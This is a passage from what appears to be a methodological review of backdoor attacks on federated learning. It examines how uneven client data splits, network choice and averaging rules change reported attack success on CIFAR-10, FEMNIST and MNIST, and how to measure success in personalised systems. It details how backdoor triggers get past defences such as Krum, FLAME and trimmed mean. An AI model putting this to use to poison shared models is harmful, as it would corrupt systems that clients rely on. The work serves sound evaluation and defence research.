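$$\mathrm{SD} = n_c\sqrt{\frac{C\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)}{N\alpha+1}}$$

When CIFAR-10 is divided among 100 clients, each client has 500 images on average. The standard deviation is about 165 images at an alpha of 0.9, 220 at 0.5 and 474 at 0.1. At 0.1, nearly a fifth of the clients have fewer than 100 images. Under the second method, every client has 500 images regardless of alpha.

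Differences in how much data clients hold affect attacks when the server weights clients by data size. At an alpha of 0.5, a malicious client one standard deviation above the average size has about 2.6 times the weight of one a standard deviation below. The malicious client that Qin and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 had about 550 images, so its weight was close to average. Choosing a different client from the same split could have made the same attack look considerably stronger or weaker.

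Papers often give alpha without naming the method, although other details can reveal it. Khan and colleagues plot client sizes that vary widely, which suggests that they drew client shares for each class. Dao and colleagues use an alpha of 0.5 and allow at most 500 training images per client. CIFAR-10 has enough training images for an average of exactly 500 per client, so either every client has 500 or the program discards some images. If they drew client shares for each class and then discarded every image above a client's limit, they would lose about 17% of the training set.

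### A cap on classes

A simpler rule limits the number of classes on each client. Zawad and colleagues vary this cap, $c$, and convert it to a "Heterogeneity Index" between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{HI}(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the number of classes in the dataset. On CIFAR-10 the index is 0 if clients may have all ten classes and 1 if each has only one.

They give the natural FEMNIST split an index of 0.2, which corresponds to a cap of about 50 of the 62 classes. The writers therefore differ in their classes as well as their style. For one CIFAR-10 experiment they give an index of 0.5, which corresponds to a cap of 5.5 classes, so the real cap was presumably five or six.

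The index doesn't measure how evenly a client's images are spread across its classes. A client with 491 frog images and one image from each of the other nine classes counts as perfectly even because it has all ten classes. The meaning of a given value also depends on the dataset. At 0.5, a FEMNIST client has about 31 classes and a CIFAR-10 client has five or six.

### Label groups

The fourth rule sorts clients into as many groups as there are classes. The program sends an image of class $c$ to group $g$ with probability

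$$P(g \mid c) = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } g = c \\ \dfrac{1-q}{C-1} & \text{if } g \neq c \end{cases}$$

and then to a random client in that group. Khan and colleagues call this the FCJ split and call $q$ the bias. (They print the second probability with $q$ in place of $1-q$, which must be a slip, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.) A larger $q$ makes the split more uneven, whereas with Dirichlet splits a smaller alpha does.

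With ten classes, a $q$ of 0.1 gives an IID split. For CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, a $q$ of 0.5 gives each client about 250 images of its group's class and 28 of each other class. A $q$ of 0.9 gives each client about 450 images of its group's class and, on average, between five and six of each other class, so a few clients will lack a class. Each client has close to 500 images in total, whatever the value of $q$.

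### Comparing splits made by different rules

Alpha, the class cap and $q$ are on different scales. One way to compare them is by the probability that two images drawn at random from the same client belong to the same class. If a client's class shares are $p_c$, this probability is $\sum_c p_c^2$. For a Dirichlet draw of class shares, its average is $(\alpha+1)/(C\alpha+1)$, and for label groups it is $q^2 + (1-q)^2/(C-1)$. With ten classes, the values are as follows.

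| Split | Chance that two images on one client share a class |
|---|---|
| IID | 10% |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.9 | 19% |
| Five classes per client, equal shares | 20% |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.5 | 25% |
| Label groups, q = 0.5 | 28% |
| Two classes per client, equal shares | 50% |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.1 | 55% |
| Label groups, q = 0.9 | 81% |

The common alphas of 0.5 and 0.9 produce fairly mild skew by this measure. At 0.5, a client's images are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among four classes.

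The measure doesn't account for every factor that affects an attack. Khan and colleagues trained a model on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed-mean defence while 20% of the clients carried out an untargeted attack. Accuracy fell from 84% to 75% with label groups and a $q$ of 0.9, but from 86% to 59% with a Dirichlet split and an alpha of 0.1, even though the Dirichlet split is less concentrated.

Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the label groups. All clients in a group have nearly the same class mix, so their updates are similar. Under a Dirichlet split, each client has its own mix, so the honest updates are spread out and a malicious update is harder to distinguish. Differences in client size may also have contributed. Either way, "non-IID" is too vague for comparing two results, even when both papers give a number for how uneven the split is.

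### Is MNIST robust?

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against malicious clients. About half used IID data, although earlier work had shown that such data is easier to defend. Only 20% used FEMNIST. The survey's abstract says about 30% used "solely" MNIST, but the main text seems to give this as the share that used it at all.

They consider MNIST a poor choice because it is "intrinsically robust", so a weak defence can look good on it. To show this, they ran an untargeted attack against trimmed mean on four datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. They report that, with FedAvg, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10.

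The figure for MNIST is not firm, although the contrast is large enough to hold despite some inconsistencies. Elsewhere in the same paper, the attack lowers MNIST accuracy from 98% to 96%. Losses can be larger with FedSGD, a training method in which clients send a single gradient instead of the result of several training steps, so training takes many more rounds. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. MNIST's robustness to untargeted attacks therefore depends partly on training finishing before the attacker can do much damage.

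Even if untargeted attacks do little harm on MNIST, backdoors may still succeed. An untargeted attack has to make the model fail on ordinary digits, which are easy to tell apart, so the model can tolerate a lot of damage before it mistakes a 3 for an 8. A backdoor only adds a response to the trigger and leaves ordinary digits alone. This may even be easier on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, because the corners of an MNIST image are almost always blank and a white patch there is unmistakable, while a CIFAR-10 photograph may have a bright patch of sky in the same place.

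There is little direct evidence on MNIST. Dao and colleagues include it in their software, but their published attack results on image data cover only CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. FEMNIST is the closest substitute for MNIST, and the results on it are mixed.

In their tests of repeated attacks without scaling, the handwritten characters in FEMNIST were no harder to attack than the photographs in CIFAR-10. Against trimmed mean, the defence used in the MNIST test, the fixed pattern's late mean ASR was 85.6% on FEMNIST and 82.6% on CIFAR-10. The edge-case attack reached 93.0% on FEMNIST and 57.3% on CIFAR-10.

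In the single-shot tests, with scaled updates, handwriting was much easier to defend. (The table calls this dataset EMNIST, presumably meaning FEMNIST.)

| Server's rule | ASR on CIFAR-10 | ASR on handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| RFA | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 100.0% |

This may be because honest updates resemble one another more on a simple task, so a scaled update stands out. Khan and colleagues make a similar argument about MNIST. But the FEMNIST server also averages updates from 30 clients per round instead of ten, which gives these rules more honest updates to compare.

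The claim that MNIST is robust thus seems to hold for attacks that send conspicuous updates, but there is no good reason to extend it to attacks with inconspicuous ones. It will remain unclear whether backdoors succeed more easily on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 until someone tests both with the same network, clients and patch.

### The same attacks on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

Dao and colleagues ran five attacks on both datasets with plain FedAvg and random client selection. The table gives the ASR averaged over the last 30 attack rounds.

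| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 65.2% | +7.0 |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 91.6% | +45.0 |
| Divided trigger | 37.8% | 0.2% | −37.6 |
| A3FL (optimised patch) | 96.9% | 60.1% | −36.8 |
| IBA (generated trigger) | 100.0% | 97.6% | −2.4 |

The ranking of the attacks changes between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, and neither dataset is generally easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, A3FL is far ahead of the edge-case attack, but on FEMNIST the edge-case attack is 31.5 points ahead of A3FL. Two papers that each tested only one of these datasets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

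Dao and colleagues conclude that attacks with optimised triggers are less effective on small greyscale images. Such images have fewer values for the attacker to adjust, so there is less room to find a good trigger. A3FL's patch has 75 values on CIFAR-10 (5×5 pixels in three colours) and 16 on FEMNIST (4×4 pixels in grey). IBA can alter the whole image, which has 3,072 values on CIFAR-10 and 784 on FEMNIST. If 784 values are enough and 16 are not, this would explain why A3FL lost 36.8 points and IBA only 2.4.

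The results with other averaging rules contradict this explanation. On FEMNIST, with the same images and patch size, A3FL's ASR rose from 60.1% with FedAvg to 86.2% with trimmed mean, 97.0% with FoolsGold and 98.6% with RFA. A patch of 16 grey pixels can therefore work almost perfectly. The ASR of the fixed pattern, which is not optimised, also rose, from 65.2% with FedAvg to 99.4% with RFA.

The ASR under FedAvg was more likely limited by how strongly the model learned the backdoor within 300 rounds. The cause could be the server's learning rate, or the smaller share that malicious clients contribute to each average when no rule discards or downweights honest updates. Running FedAvg for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would test this. If A3FL's ASR on FEMNIST then rose towards 100%, image size could not have been the main obstacle.

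The results that the explanation is meant to cover are also reported inconsistently. Dao and colleagues write that ASR on FEMNIST peaks at around 80% and then falls to 60%. In their table, however, the highest ASR in any round is 61.6% for A3FL and 98.1% for IBA, so neither attack fits the description.

Image size can't explain the other two large differences, because those triggers are not optimised. The edge-case attacks differ in their task as well as their dataset, since a 7 looks much more like a 1 than a plane looks like a truck. Some of the 91.6% might be ordinary misreadings, and only testing the same 7s on a clean model would rule that out. With Robust Learning Rate the ASR on these images was 0.0%, which suggests such misreadings are rare, unless that model had stopped working.

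The divided trigger's ASR of 0.2% on FEMNIST is the strangest result. The attack did worse there than on CIFAR-10, even though two or more attackers are selected in the same round about four times out of five on FEMNIST and about one time in four on CIFAR-10. If random selection were what weakens the attack, as Dao and colleagues argue, it should have done better on FEMNIST.

The small size of the pieces may be the reason. If the attackers divide a 16-pixel patch four ways, each trains with only four pixels. A programming error is also possible. The attack's ASR on FEMNIST was at most 0.3% under all eight averaging rules, even those under which the fixed pattern exceeded 98%, so the model seems never to have learned the backdoor. Dao and colleagues warn that a misplaced trigger in their software could make a backdoor ineffective.

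The two experiments differ in nearly every other setting too.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | LeNet |
| Clients | 100 | 3,550 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 30 |
| Malicious clients per round, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Images per client, on average | At most 500 | 227 |
| Split | Dirichlet, alpha 0.5 | By writer |
| Patch | 5×5, colour | 4×4, grey |
| Classes | 10 | 62 |

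The choice of network could explain some of the differences. Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and the same attacks. A small grid patch had an ASR of 89.2% on ResNet-18 and 76.5% on the small network, while the faint Hello Kitty picture had ASRs of 97.5% and 76.7%. These gaps of 13 and 21 points on a single dataset are larger than the 7-point difference between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST for the fixed pattern.

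If LeNet is harder to backdoor than ResNet-18, the fixed pattern did better on FEMNIST despite the network, and the dataset's effect is larger than 7 points. The network could then account for part of A3FL's 36.8-point loss.

Qin and colleagues allow a somewhat better comparison of datasets because they trained nearly the same small network on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. Of their four triggers, the grid patch was the most successful on FEMNIST and the Hello Kitty picture was the most successful on CIFAR-10, though it beat the patch by only 0.2 points on that network. The best trigger may therefore depend on the dataset even when the network doesn't change. But they divided FEMNIST by writer among 200 clients and CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet split, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of how they were divided.

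Separating these influences would take runs that change one setting at a time. To test image size alone, an experimenter could shrink CIFAR-10 to 28×28 grey pixels and keep its clients, split and network. To test the network, they could train LeNet on the original CIFAR-10 images. To test the split, they could shuffle FEMNIST's characters among the writers, so that each client keeps the same number of images but no longer has only its own writer's handwriting.

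## How uneven client data changes the reported attack success

Studies that varied how data was split among clients, while keeping the dataset and network the same, reached conflicting results. On uneven data, backdoors succeeded less often in some studies and more often in others. In two studies they succeeded almost every time, whatever the split. An uneven split changes the attacker's data, the honest clients' updates, the accuracy of the global model and the reliability of some defences, and these changes can raise ASR or lower it.

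### The most detailed study

Zawad and colleagues tested the divided trigger, without scaling the updates, on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Sent140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative. They varied the maximum number of classes per client so that their Heterogeneity Index ranged from 0 (evenly distributed data) to 1 (one class per client). In each round, half the clients were malicious and added the trigger to half the examples in each batch. The attacker therefore poisoned about a quarter of the examples in a round, compared with about 0.55% of all training data in Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test.

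At each level of the index, they ran the attack ten times with different data for the malicious clients. The median ASR fell as the data became more uneven, and the ten results spread further apart. They saw the same pattern when they used Gaussian sampling to make the data uneven. Their explanation is that a client with few classes overfits to them, and the features it learns for those classes outweigh the trigger.

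The Sent140 results are weaker evidence than the others. The dataset has two classes, so each client holds either one or both, and limiting the classes per client allows only an index of 0 or 1. Training also lasted ten rounds, compared with 2,000 on FEMNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10.

Zawad and colleagues then fixed the index and tried 25 different class mixes for the malicious clients, leaving the honest clients' data alone. ASR varied considerably from one mix to another. They measured the distance between the attackers' mix and the overall training data with the chi-squared statistic:

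$$\chi^2 = \sum_{c} \frac{(o_c - e_c)^2}{e_c}$$

Here $o_c$ is the frequency of class $c$ in the malicious clients' data and $e_c$ is its frequency in all the training data. ASR tended to be higher when the distance was small. In one test, misleading the attackers about the overall mix of classes raised the distance to about 0.8, and the average ASR fell from about 80% to 46%.

A distance of 0.8 is not extreme. If the frequencies are shares, the $C$ classes are equally common and each client's class shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, the average distance is

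$$\mathrm{E}[\chi^2] = \frac{C-1}{C\alpha+1}$$

For ten classes and an alpha of 1, this is also about 0.8. So even under a mild Dirichlet split, an ordinary client's data may be unrepresentative enough to weaken an attack substantially.

The decline in ASR also depended on when the malicious clients trained on their poisoned examples. Most attacks mix these examples evenly through local training. ASR was higher when the attackers saved them for the end, and this advantage grew as the data became more uneven. Zawad and colleagues conclude that uneven data is "more of a curse than a redemption" for security. The decline they first found is still informative about attacks that mix poisoned examples evenly, but it does not show that uneven data protects a model from an attacker who adapts.

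### Five other studies

Wen and colleagues also found lower ASRs on non-IID data, which they created with a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 1. For both of their attacks, in consecutive and in random rounds, the average ASR after the last attack was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than on IID data.

Fang and Chen found the opposite with F3BA, an attack that changes some of the model's parameters directly and optimises the trigger. As alpha fell, ASR rose and clean accuracy dropped on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. All ten clients took part in every round, so random client selection could not have affected these results.

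*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) also reports higher ASRs on uneven data. The system it studies has no server. Each participant keeps its own model and averages it with updates from its neighbours. The reported ASR is an average over many models, so it is only indirect evidence about a single global model.

Two studies found that uneven client data had almost no effect on attack success. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that generates faint triggers and lets the attacker choose the target label at test time. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that trains the model to represent triggered images much as it represents images of the target class.

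The table also includes a study of defences by Yan and colleagues.

| Study | Datasets | Split, from even to uneven | Malicious clients | Participation | Defence | ASR on more uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues | FEMNIST, Sent140, CIFAR-10 | Class limit, index 0 to 1 | Half of each round | Every round | None | Lower, more variable |
| Wen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | IID, then Dirichlet with alpha 1 | One per attacked round | Consecutive or random rounds | Limit on update size | 7 to 12 points lower |
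| Fang and Chen | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | Dirichlet, falling alpha | 1 of 10 | Every round | None | Higher |
| Syros and colleagues | EMNIST digits | IID, then Dirichlet with alpha 10, 1 and 0.1 | 3 of 60 | Every round | None | Higher |
| Nguyen and colleagues (Venomancer) | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Dirichlet, alpha 0.9 to 0.2 | 2 of 100 | Every round | None | 6 points higher on Fashion-MNIST, otherwise within 1 point |
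| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs | Dirichlet, alpha 1,000 to 0.5 | 1 of 100 | Random, about ten rounds | None | Within 1 point |
| Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | "IID", then 0.9 and 0.5 | 10 of 100 | Random | Several | Higher with most defences |

The Venomancer and SPA tests had little chance of detecting an effect. SPA's ASR was at least 99.2% on every dataset at every alpha, so it had almost no room to rise, and a moderate weakening of the backdoor might not have lowered it visibly. Repeating the sweep with a fixed trigger would have been more informative, because that trigger reached only 67.0% in the same set-up on CIFAR-10 at an alpha of 1. For Venomancer, a sweep with one malicious client instead of two would have been better, because its ASR on Fashion-MNIST was 83.4% with only one.

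Both attacks also optimise their triggers, and an optimised trigger may fool even an unpoisoned model. Zhu and colleagues say their attack exploits a "natural backdoor" in the global model. With Multi-Krum as the defence, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.96%, compared with 0.40% for the fixed trigger. If the trigger hardly needs poisoned updates, its success can't depend much on how those updates combine with honest ones, or on how the data is split among clients.

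The only visible change in the Venomancer results is on Fashion-MNIST, where ASR was 92.7% at an alpha of 0.9 and 98.4% at 0.2. A lower alpha usually means more uneven data, so on that reading ASR rose as the data became more uneven. But Nguyen and colleagues describe 0 as homogeneous and 1 as completely non-IID, which would mean that ASR fell. They probably used a standard Dirichlet function and described it wrongly. Clean accuracy doesn't show which reading is right, because it differed by only half a point between the two settings.

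### When the attacker lacks some classes

Uneven client data can lower ASR in two ways. A malicious client that holds only images of cats and dogs can train the trigger only on those classes, so in an all-to-one test the model may not respond to the trigger on an image of a truck. If the client instead holds mostly target-class images, adding the trigger to them teaches the model little because they already have the label the attacker wants.

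When there are several attackers, some can hold classes that others lack. Ten malicious clients that each hold one randomly chosen class out of ten cover about 6.5 classes on average. A single attacker has only its own classes, so ASR should fall most in tests with one malicious client. Yet Fang and Chen used only one malicious client, and their ASR rose. Either something else outweighed the missing classes, or an attack that optimises its trigger and edits parameters directly depends less on having examples of every class.

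Which classes of image an attacker needs also depends on the attack. SPA needs target-class images to imitate, and Zhu and colleagues name their scarcity as the main difficulty with uneven data. They argue that an optimised trigger needs only a few such images because it already lies close to the target class. An ordinary fixed-pattern attack needs images from the other classes and none from the target class.

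Wen and colleagues' results don't clearly show that uneven data weakens their attack, Anticipate, more than the baseline. Anticipate simulates honest updates using the attacker's own images, so the simulation should be worse when those images are unrepresentative. Uneven data reduced attack success more for Anticipate than for the baseline when the attacker took part in consecutive rounds (10 points against 7), but less when it took part in random rounds (7 against 12).

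### When honest clients disagree

Honest clients that hold different classes send updates that point in different directions. Syros and colleagues think this helps the attacker because fewer honest clients hold enough correctly labelled examples of any one class, so the malicious updates outweigh theirs. With ten classes and an alpha of 0.1, only about four clients in ten have more than 1% of their images in a given class.

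Zawad and colleagues start from the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion, that strong local features outweigh the trigger. The size of the malicious updates might explain the difference. Syros and colleagues' attackers multiplied their updates by ten, while Zawad and colleagues' attackers sent theirs unscaled. A scaled update could dominate honest updates that partly cancel each other out, while an unscaled one could have little effect.

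F3BA's ASR rose even though it does not scale its updates, so scaling can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues' baseline scales its updates up to the server's limit, and its ASR fell. Running one attack with and without scaling on the same splits would show how much scaling affects ASR.

### When the global model is less accurate

Uneven data usually lowers clean accuracy or slows training. One way this can raise the attack success rate (ASR) is through ordinary mistakes that happen to match the target label. With ten classes and evenly spread mistakes, a fall in accuracy from 72% to 50% would raise a clean model's ASR only from about 3% to about 6%. The rise could be much larger if the model predicts the target class too often, as may happen when many clients in recent rounds held data from that class.

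Uneven data may also raise the reported attack success by making the backdoor itself more effective. If a model has learned the ordinary features of trucks poorly, those features counteract the trigger less, so the same poisoned updates may change more of its predictions.

The studies fit this account loosely. ASR rose in the tests by Fang and Chen, where accuracy dropped, and in those by Syros and colleagues, where accuracy improved more slowly. ASR hardly changed in the SPA tests, where CIFAR-10 accuracy was 92.9% at an alpha of 1,000 and 91.6% at 0.5. Zhu and colleagues began their attack after 2,000 rounds of honest training, so the model had already learned the main task. But the very high ASRs in those tests would have hidden any effect.

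The reported ASR also depends on the round at which the experimenter measures it. In several tests, Syros and colleagues compare attacks when the models reach a set accuracy, such as 90%. Models trained on uneven data need more rounds to get there, which gives the attacker more rounds to poison them. If the experimenter instead compares models after a fixed number of rounds, the models differ in how well they have learned the main task. In one test, Syros and colleagues found the same ASR, 99%, for an IID split and a Dirichlet split with an alpha of 10 once the models had converged. Mild unevenness may therefore affect how quickly a backdoor forms more than how well it works in the end.

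### Defences that compare clients

Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest, which works best if honest updates resemble one another. Zawad and colleagues compared each client's final layer with that of the previous global model using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of parameters point in the same direction. As the data became more uneven, the honest clients' similarity fell, and some honest clients looked more suspicious than malicious ones. A server that rejects the least similar updates would then discard honest updates and keep those that carry the backdoor.

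Clustering can fail for the same reason. Fang and Chen report that DeepSight, which groups clients before deciding which to reject, forms unstable groups on non-IID data and often behaves like plain FedAvg. They tested DeepSight at only one alpha and used FedAvg for their sweep over alphas, so their results don't show how quickly DeepSight gets worse as the data becomes less even.

This mechanism can't explain why the studies disagree about the direction of the split's effect, because Zawad and colleagues, Fang and Chen, and Syros and colleagues all measured that effect without a defence. The effect on defences adds to any effect the split has on the attack itself.

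In the most direct comparison of defences, Yan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a fixed pattern and found that, with most existing defences, ASR rose and clean accuracy fell as the data became more uneven. Without a defence, the average ASR was already 97.9% at their default setting of 0.9, so more uneven data could barely raise it. The results with defences had much more room to change, so they are better evidence about the defences than about the backdoor.

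Yan and colleagues' own defence, FedBAP, kept ASR low at every setting they tried. In FedBAP, each client looks for a pattern that strongly affects the model's predictions, adds it to some of its images and trains the model to label them correctly. Uneven data probably did little harm because the server does not have to check which updates look normal, although the most uneven setting tested was only 0.5.

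A defence by Syros and colleagues also avoids comparing clients with one another. Each participant limits the size of its neighbours' updates more strictly than the size of its own. This reduced ASR to zero within 100 rounds on both IID data and a Dirichlet split with an alpha of 1, though clean accuracy improved more slowly on the uneven data. The method requires every participant to have its own model, so a central server could not use it in the same form.

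Other factors sometimes affect a defence more than uneven client data does. Zhu et al. and Yan et al. both tested fixed triggers on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and 100 clients, ten per round, with almost the same unevenness setting.

| Server's rule | ASR, Zhu and colleagues (alpha 1) | ASR, Yan and colleagues (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.0% | 97.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| FLAME | 0.3% | 93.4% |

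The gap for FLAME is 93 points. Zhu and colleagues used one malicious client, which took part about ten times after 2,000 honest rounds. Yan and colleagues used ten malicious clients and trained for only 200 rounds. These differences in the attacks are a much more likely cause of the gap than the difference between 0.9 and 1, so comparing the two papers does not show how non-IID data affects attack success.

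Zawad and colleagues propose two remedies. In one, the server keeps a small IID dataset and trains every client's model on it before averaging. This lowered ASR from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10 and from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST. They don't give the clean accuracy alongside these figures, so the remedy's effect on it is unclear. The server also needs data equal to a tenth of the whole dataset.

The other remedy makes each client wait a minimum number of rounds before it can take part again. On CIFAR-10, ASR was 83% with a wait of ten rounds and 23% with a wait of 20. These results don't fit the published set-up, which has 200 clients and draws 20 per round. Without repeats, the server would run out of clients after ten rounds, so a wait of 20 is possible only if it draws fewer clients per round. That would change the experiment in other ways, so the drop in ASR may not come from the longer wait.

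### Why one alpha is not enough

Most papers report results at a single default alpha. The table below compares the common alpha values for ten equally frequent classes when the program draws class shares for each client.

| Alpha | Average chi-squared distance from the overall mix | Clients with under 1% of a given class | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 62% | Lowest value in Syros and colleagues |
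| 0.2 | 3.0 | 46% | Lowest value in Nguyen and colleagues (Venomancer) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 23% | Default in Venomancer; also Dao and colleagues |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | Bagdasaryan and colleagues |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9% | Default in Fang and Chen and in Zhu and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% | Syros and colleagues |

An attacker with one client will probably have examples of nearly every class at an alpha of 0.9, but will have almost no examples of four or five classes at 0.2. An attack or defence that works at 0.9 may therefore fail at 0.2, and testing at only one value would not reveal this. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.9 changes almost nothing, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 doubles the average distance.

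Researchers also disagree about how uneven the data is at a given alpha. Fang and Chen call their default of 1 "extremely non-i.i.d", Zhu and colleagues treat 10 as IID, and Yan and colleagues treat 1 as IID. If Yan and colleagues did use a Dirichlet split with an alpha of 1 for their IID runs, their baseline data was already uneven, and lowering alpha from 1 to 0.9 could not have shown much.

It is also unclear which splitting rule Yan and colleagues used. They call their setting a concentration parameter, a name for the Dirichlet alpha, but for the method of dividing the images they cite the paper that introduced the label-group split, under which 0.9 would be severely uneven. They describe smaller values as more uneven, which suggests that they used the Dirichlet rule.

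A sweep should include a truly IID split, at least one value well below 0.5, and results for settings in between. As the data becomes less even, an attack could first grow stronger because honest clients begin to disagree, then weaken once the attacker lacks too many classes. Comparing only 0.1 with IID data might then show no difference.

### Variation between splits at one alpha

Two splits drawn at the same alpha can be quite different. The malicious client may hold a nearly representative set of images in one and mostly frogs in the other. Zawad and colleagues tested 25 class mixes and found that the mix can greatly affect attack success even when the level of unevenness stays the same.

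Clients can also hold different amounts of data. Fang and Chen's server weights clients by data size, and their sweep had ten clients. If the program drew the clients' shares separately for each class, the attacker's weight on CIFAR-10 would average 10%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points at an alpha of 1 and 6.7 points at 0.1. A single split at 0.1 could easily give the attacker a weight of 3% or 17%. The ASR might then change because of the attacker's weight rather than the mix of classes.

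If ASR varies between splits with a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing two alphas using one split each gives a 95% margin of error of about ±42 points for the difference. With ten splits each, the margin is about ±13 points, still more than the 7-to-12-point differences that Wen and colleagues found. The real variation may be smaller, but a paper that uses one split per alpha can't show that it is.

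Repeating a run with new random seeds helps only if each seed also draws a new split of the data among clients. Otherwise the repeats show only the variation from training and client selection, because the attacker has the same data in every run, whether that data helps or hurts the attack. An experimenter can also keep one split and make a different client malicious in each run. This shows how much the result depends on the attacker's data, but not how much it depends on how the data was divided among the honest clients.

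Syros and colleagues report highly variable results on non-IID data before their models converged. That test used a split with an alpha of 10, which gives all the participants similar data. They average only three runs, so some of the variation may come from other sources of randomness.

### Comparisons that would isolate the effect

Ordinary sweeps make the attacker's data and the honest clients' data uneven at the same time. An experimenter could separate the two effects with four runs.

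| Honest clients' data | Attacker's data | What changes from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| IID | IID | Nothing (baseline) |
| IID | Uneven | The attacker lacks some classes |
| Uneven | IID | Honest clients disagree, and accuracy may fall |
| Uneven | Uneven | Both, as in most published sweeps |

None of the sweeps described here made the honest clients' data more uneven while leaving the attackers' data unchanged. Zawad and colleagues came closest when they varied only the attackers' data.

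All four runs should use the same number of images per client, equal weights in the average and the same sequence of selected clients. The attack should use a fixed trigger and be weak enough that its ASR is about 50% in the baseline run, so that the ASR can rise or fall. The experimenter would then repeat the four runs on perhaps ten splits at each alpha, using the same splits for every attack.

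The experimenter also needs a clean model's ASR for every split to tell whether lower accuracy explains a rise in ASR. Measuring ASR both after a fixed number of rounds and at a fixed clean accuracy would show whether the backdoor is stronger or has only had more time to form.

The experimenter should test defences last, on the same splits. If ASR rises by 5 points on uneven data with FedAvg and by 30 points with Multi-Krum, about 25 of the 30 points come from the defence working less well. This subtraction is reliable only if the ASRs are not close to 0% or 100%. The experimenter should also record how many honest and malicious updates the defence rejects on each split.

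## Measuring attacks when each client has its own model

Uneven data is also the main reason to give each client its own model. One global model may work badly for some clients, so personalised methods let each client adapt all or part of it to local data. An attack on such a system has no single ASR, because each client's model responds differently to the trigger. To report one number, a researcher has to choose which clients to test, which images to use and how to combine the results.

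### Combining many success rates

If $f_i$ is client $i$'s personalised model, its ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_i = \frac{\#\{\,j : y_j \neq \tau \ \text{and}\ f_i(T(x_j)) = \tau\,\}}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of the client's test images that do not already belong to the target class. Most papers report the plain mean over a set of clients, $H$. A pooled rate would count every image equally instead:

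$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\mathrm{ASR}_i \qquad\quad \text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} n_i\,\mathrm{ASR}_i}{\sum_{i \in H} n_i}$$

Suppose one client has 10 eligible images and an ASR of 100%, and another has 90 eligible images and an ASR of 0%. The mean of the two ASRs is 50%, and the pooled rate is 10%.

$H$ should contain only honest clients, because the attacker may have trained its own model on the trigger. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) averages over honest clients only, and Qin and colleagues leave out the malicious client's test images. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages over all clients, including the compromised ones. This makes little difference in its tests, where the attacker controls at most 1% of the clients.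 But if 10 of 100 clients were malicious and their models had an ASR of 100%, an average of 5% over the honest clients would become 14.5% over all clients.

Testing each client on its own images shows how often the trigger would work on the inputs that client handles. A common test set is better for comparing the clients' models, since every model sees the same images. Qin and colleagues test on the clients' own images when the trigger is an added pattern, and on a common set for edge-case triggers.

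A client's own test set can contain very few eligible images. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the training images of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 split with an alpha of 0.1. One client has 442 deer among its 500 images. If it also has 100 test images in the same proportions and the target label is "deer", only about 12 of them are eligible, and the margin of error at an ASR of 50% is roughly ±28 points. A plain mean across clients gives this client the same weight as one with 100 eligible images. A client whose test images are all deer has no ASR, because the denominator is zero.

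Counting the deer as successes would be worse, because a model without a backdoor would then score about 88% on this client just by recognising deer. The average over all clients would still be about 10%, as it is for a global model, so readers could not tell from the average that some individual scores are meaningless.

Published results suggest that some researchers include test images that already belong to the target class when they calculate ASR. In Lyu and colleagues' runs without an attack, the ASR is between 8.7% and 10.5% on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, and between 0.9% and 1.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. These figures are close to the target class's share of the data, whereas ordinary mistakes alone would give about 1% and 0.3%. Fan and colleagues measured between 10.1% and 11.1% on CIFAR-10 with models that had never received a poisoned update. An ASR of 10% in either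 paper's CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST results therefore probably means that the attack failed completely.

### What a mean hides

Suppose a backdoor has an ASR of 90% on 15 clients and 5% on the other 85. The mean is

$$0.15 \times 90\% + 0.85 \times 5\% = 17.75\%$$

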